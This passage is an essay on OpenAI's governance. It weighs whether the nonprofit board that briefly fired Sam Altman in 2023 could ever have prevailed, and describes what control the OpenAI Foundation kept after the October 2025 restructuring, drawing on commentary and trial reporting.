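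Other writers thought even excellent directors would have lost. *OpenAI Was Never Going to Save Us From the Robot Apocalypse* (2023) called OpenAI's plan for controlling AI through its board "completely unworkable". It argued that a company that needs many billions of dollars will end up deferring to the people who provide them, whatever its legal documents say. Fortune (2023) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who pointed out that the investors had no governance rights but "they have the money". Levine wrote that the directors could keep running OpenAI forever, but there would be little point if everyone had left to join Altman at Microsoft.

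Ben Thompson made a similar argument from Microsoft's side in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written after Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman. He called the weekend a "phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Microsoft already held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI, and now seemed about to hire OpenAI's staff as well.

This account explains why the directors' mistakes did them so much damage, but it makes their defeat look more certain than it was. On the night of 19 November, Microsoft was publicly ready to work with Shear. The board's position collapsed the next day, when the staff letter circulated and even Sutskever signed it. He and Murati changed sides for reasons other than Microsoft's money. If they had stood by their complaints in public, fewer colleagues might have signed, and an offer of jobs at Microsoft would then have been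 much less of a threat.

A third view is that the nonprofit did its job and others then overpowered it. Altman had promoted the board as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important". Five months later it fired him, and no investor had the power to stop it. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia University law blog, criticized the press for not making the charity's legal purposes "the star of the show", since OpenAI existed to serve them. On this view, the directors were doing what the law required, and the outcry over a popular executive was irrelevant.

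The philosopher Toby Ord gave the obvious reply when Guest and Meaker (2023) interviewed him for *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board's decision to remove Altman lasted only five days, too short a time to provide much protection. The directors won some concessions in exchange for letting him return as chief executive, but he rejoined the board less than four months later.

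The directors had real legal power and used it, but they had no other leverage, because other people controlled the computers and the staff could walk out. A better-prepared board might still have won, so Lopatto is right to dwell on how badly this one performed. But in her published texts she never asks what a competent board would have done about the share sale or about a supplier that was hiring OpenAI's staff, so she can't be cited for or against the view that the structure was hopeless.

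### The nonprofit's powers since 2023

Desmond-Hellmann joined the board with Altman in March 2024, as did Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Over the next ten months the board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety; and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Simo left the board in 2025 to become an OpenAI executive, and Larry Summers resigned that November. These directors had far more experience of large institutions than the old board.

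In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' returns. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the corporation and Microsoft 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

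The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control". The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, describes more exactly what the Foundation kept.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
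| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | In safety and security decisions, and by appointing the company's directors |

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, so it can still bring about Altman's dismissal by choosing directors who will vote for it. But other shareholders can also remove directors, and the mission no longer automatically outranks profit on ordinary commercial questions, so the Foundation has less say over the business than the old board had.

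Lopatto has written about the restructuring only in live posts on the testimony. She reported Taylor's explanation that the Foundation could do more because it could now sell shares to pay for work such as Alzheimer's research. She also enjoyed OpenAI's expert witnesses, one of whom, John Coates, said that he would rather have 30 percent of $200 billion than "a much larger share of a much smaller pie". His point answers Musk's complaint that insiders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, but it does not address control, since a rich charity can still be unable to overrule a company it partly owns.

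The trial was a poor place to settle that question. Lopatto reported that the judge had kept testimony about the restructuring short because Molo told her it was not a focus of the case, and that she was annoyed when his side then treated it as central.

Some charity leaders doubt that the Foundation is independent. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics called Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. When Molo asked Altman in court whether he would ever fire himself as the company's chief executive, he replied, "I have no current plans to do so".

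Directors who wanted to remove Altman now would have an advantage over the old board, because OpenAI depends less on a single backer. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon have each invested more than Microsoft, according to testimony that Lopatto reported. But Altman put the total raised at about $175 billion, so much more money would be at risk than in 2023, and the staff still own shares.

The Foundation has used its power over safety in smaller ways. Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model's release.
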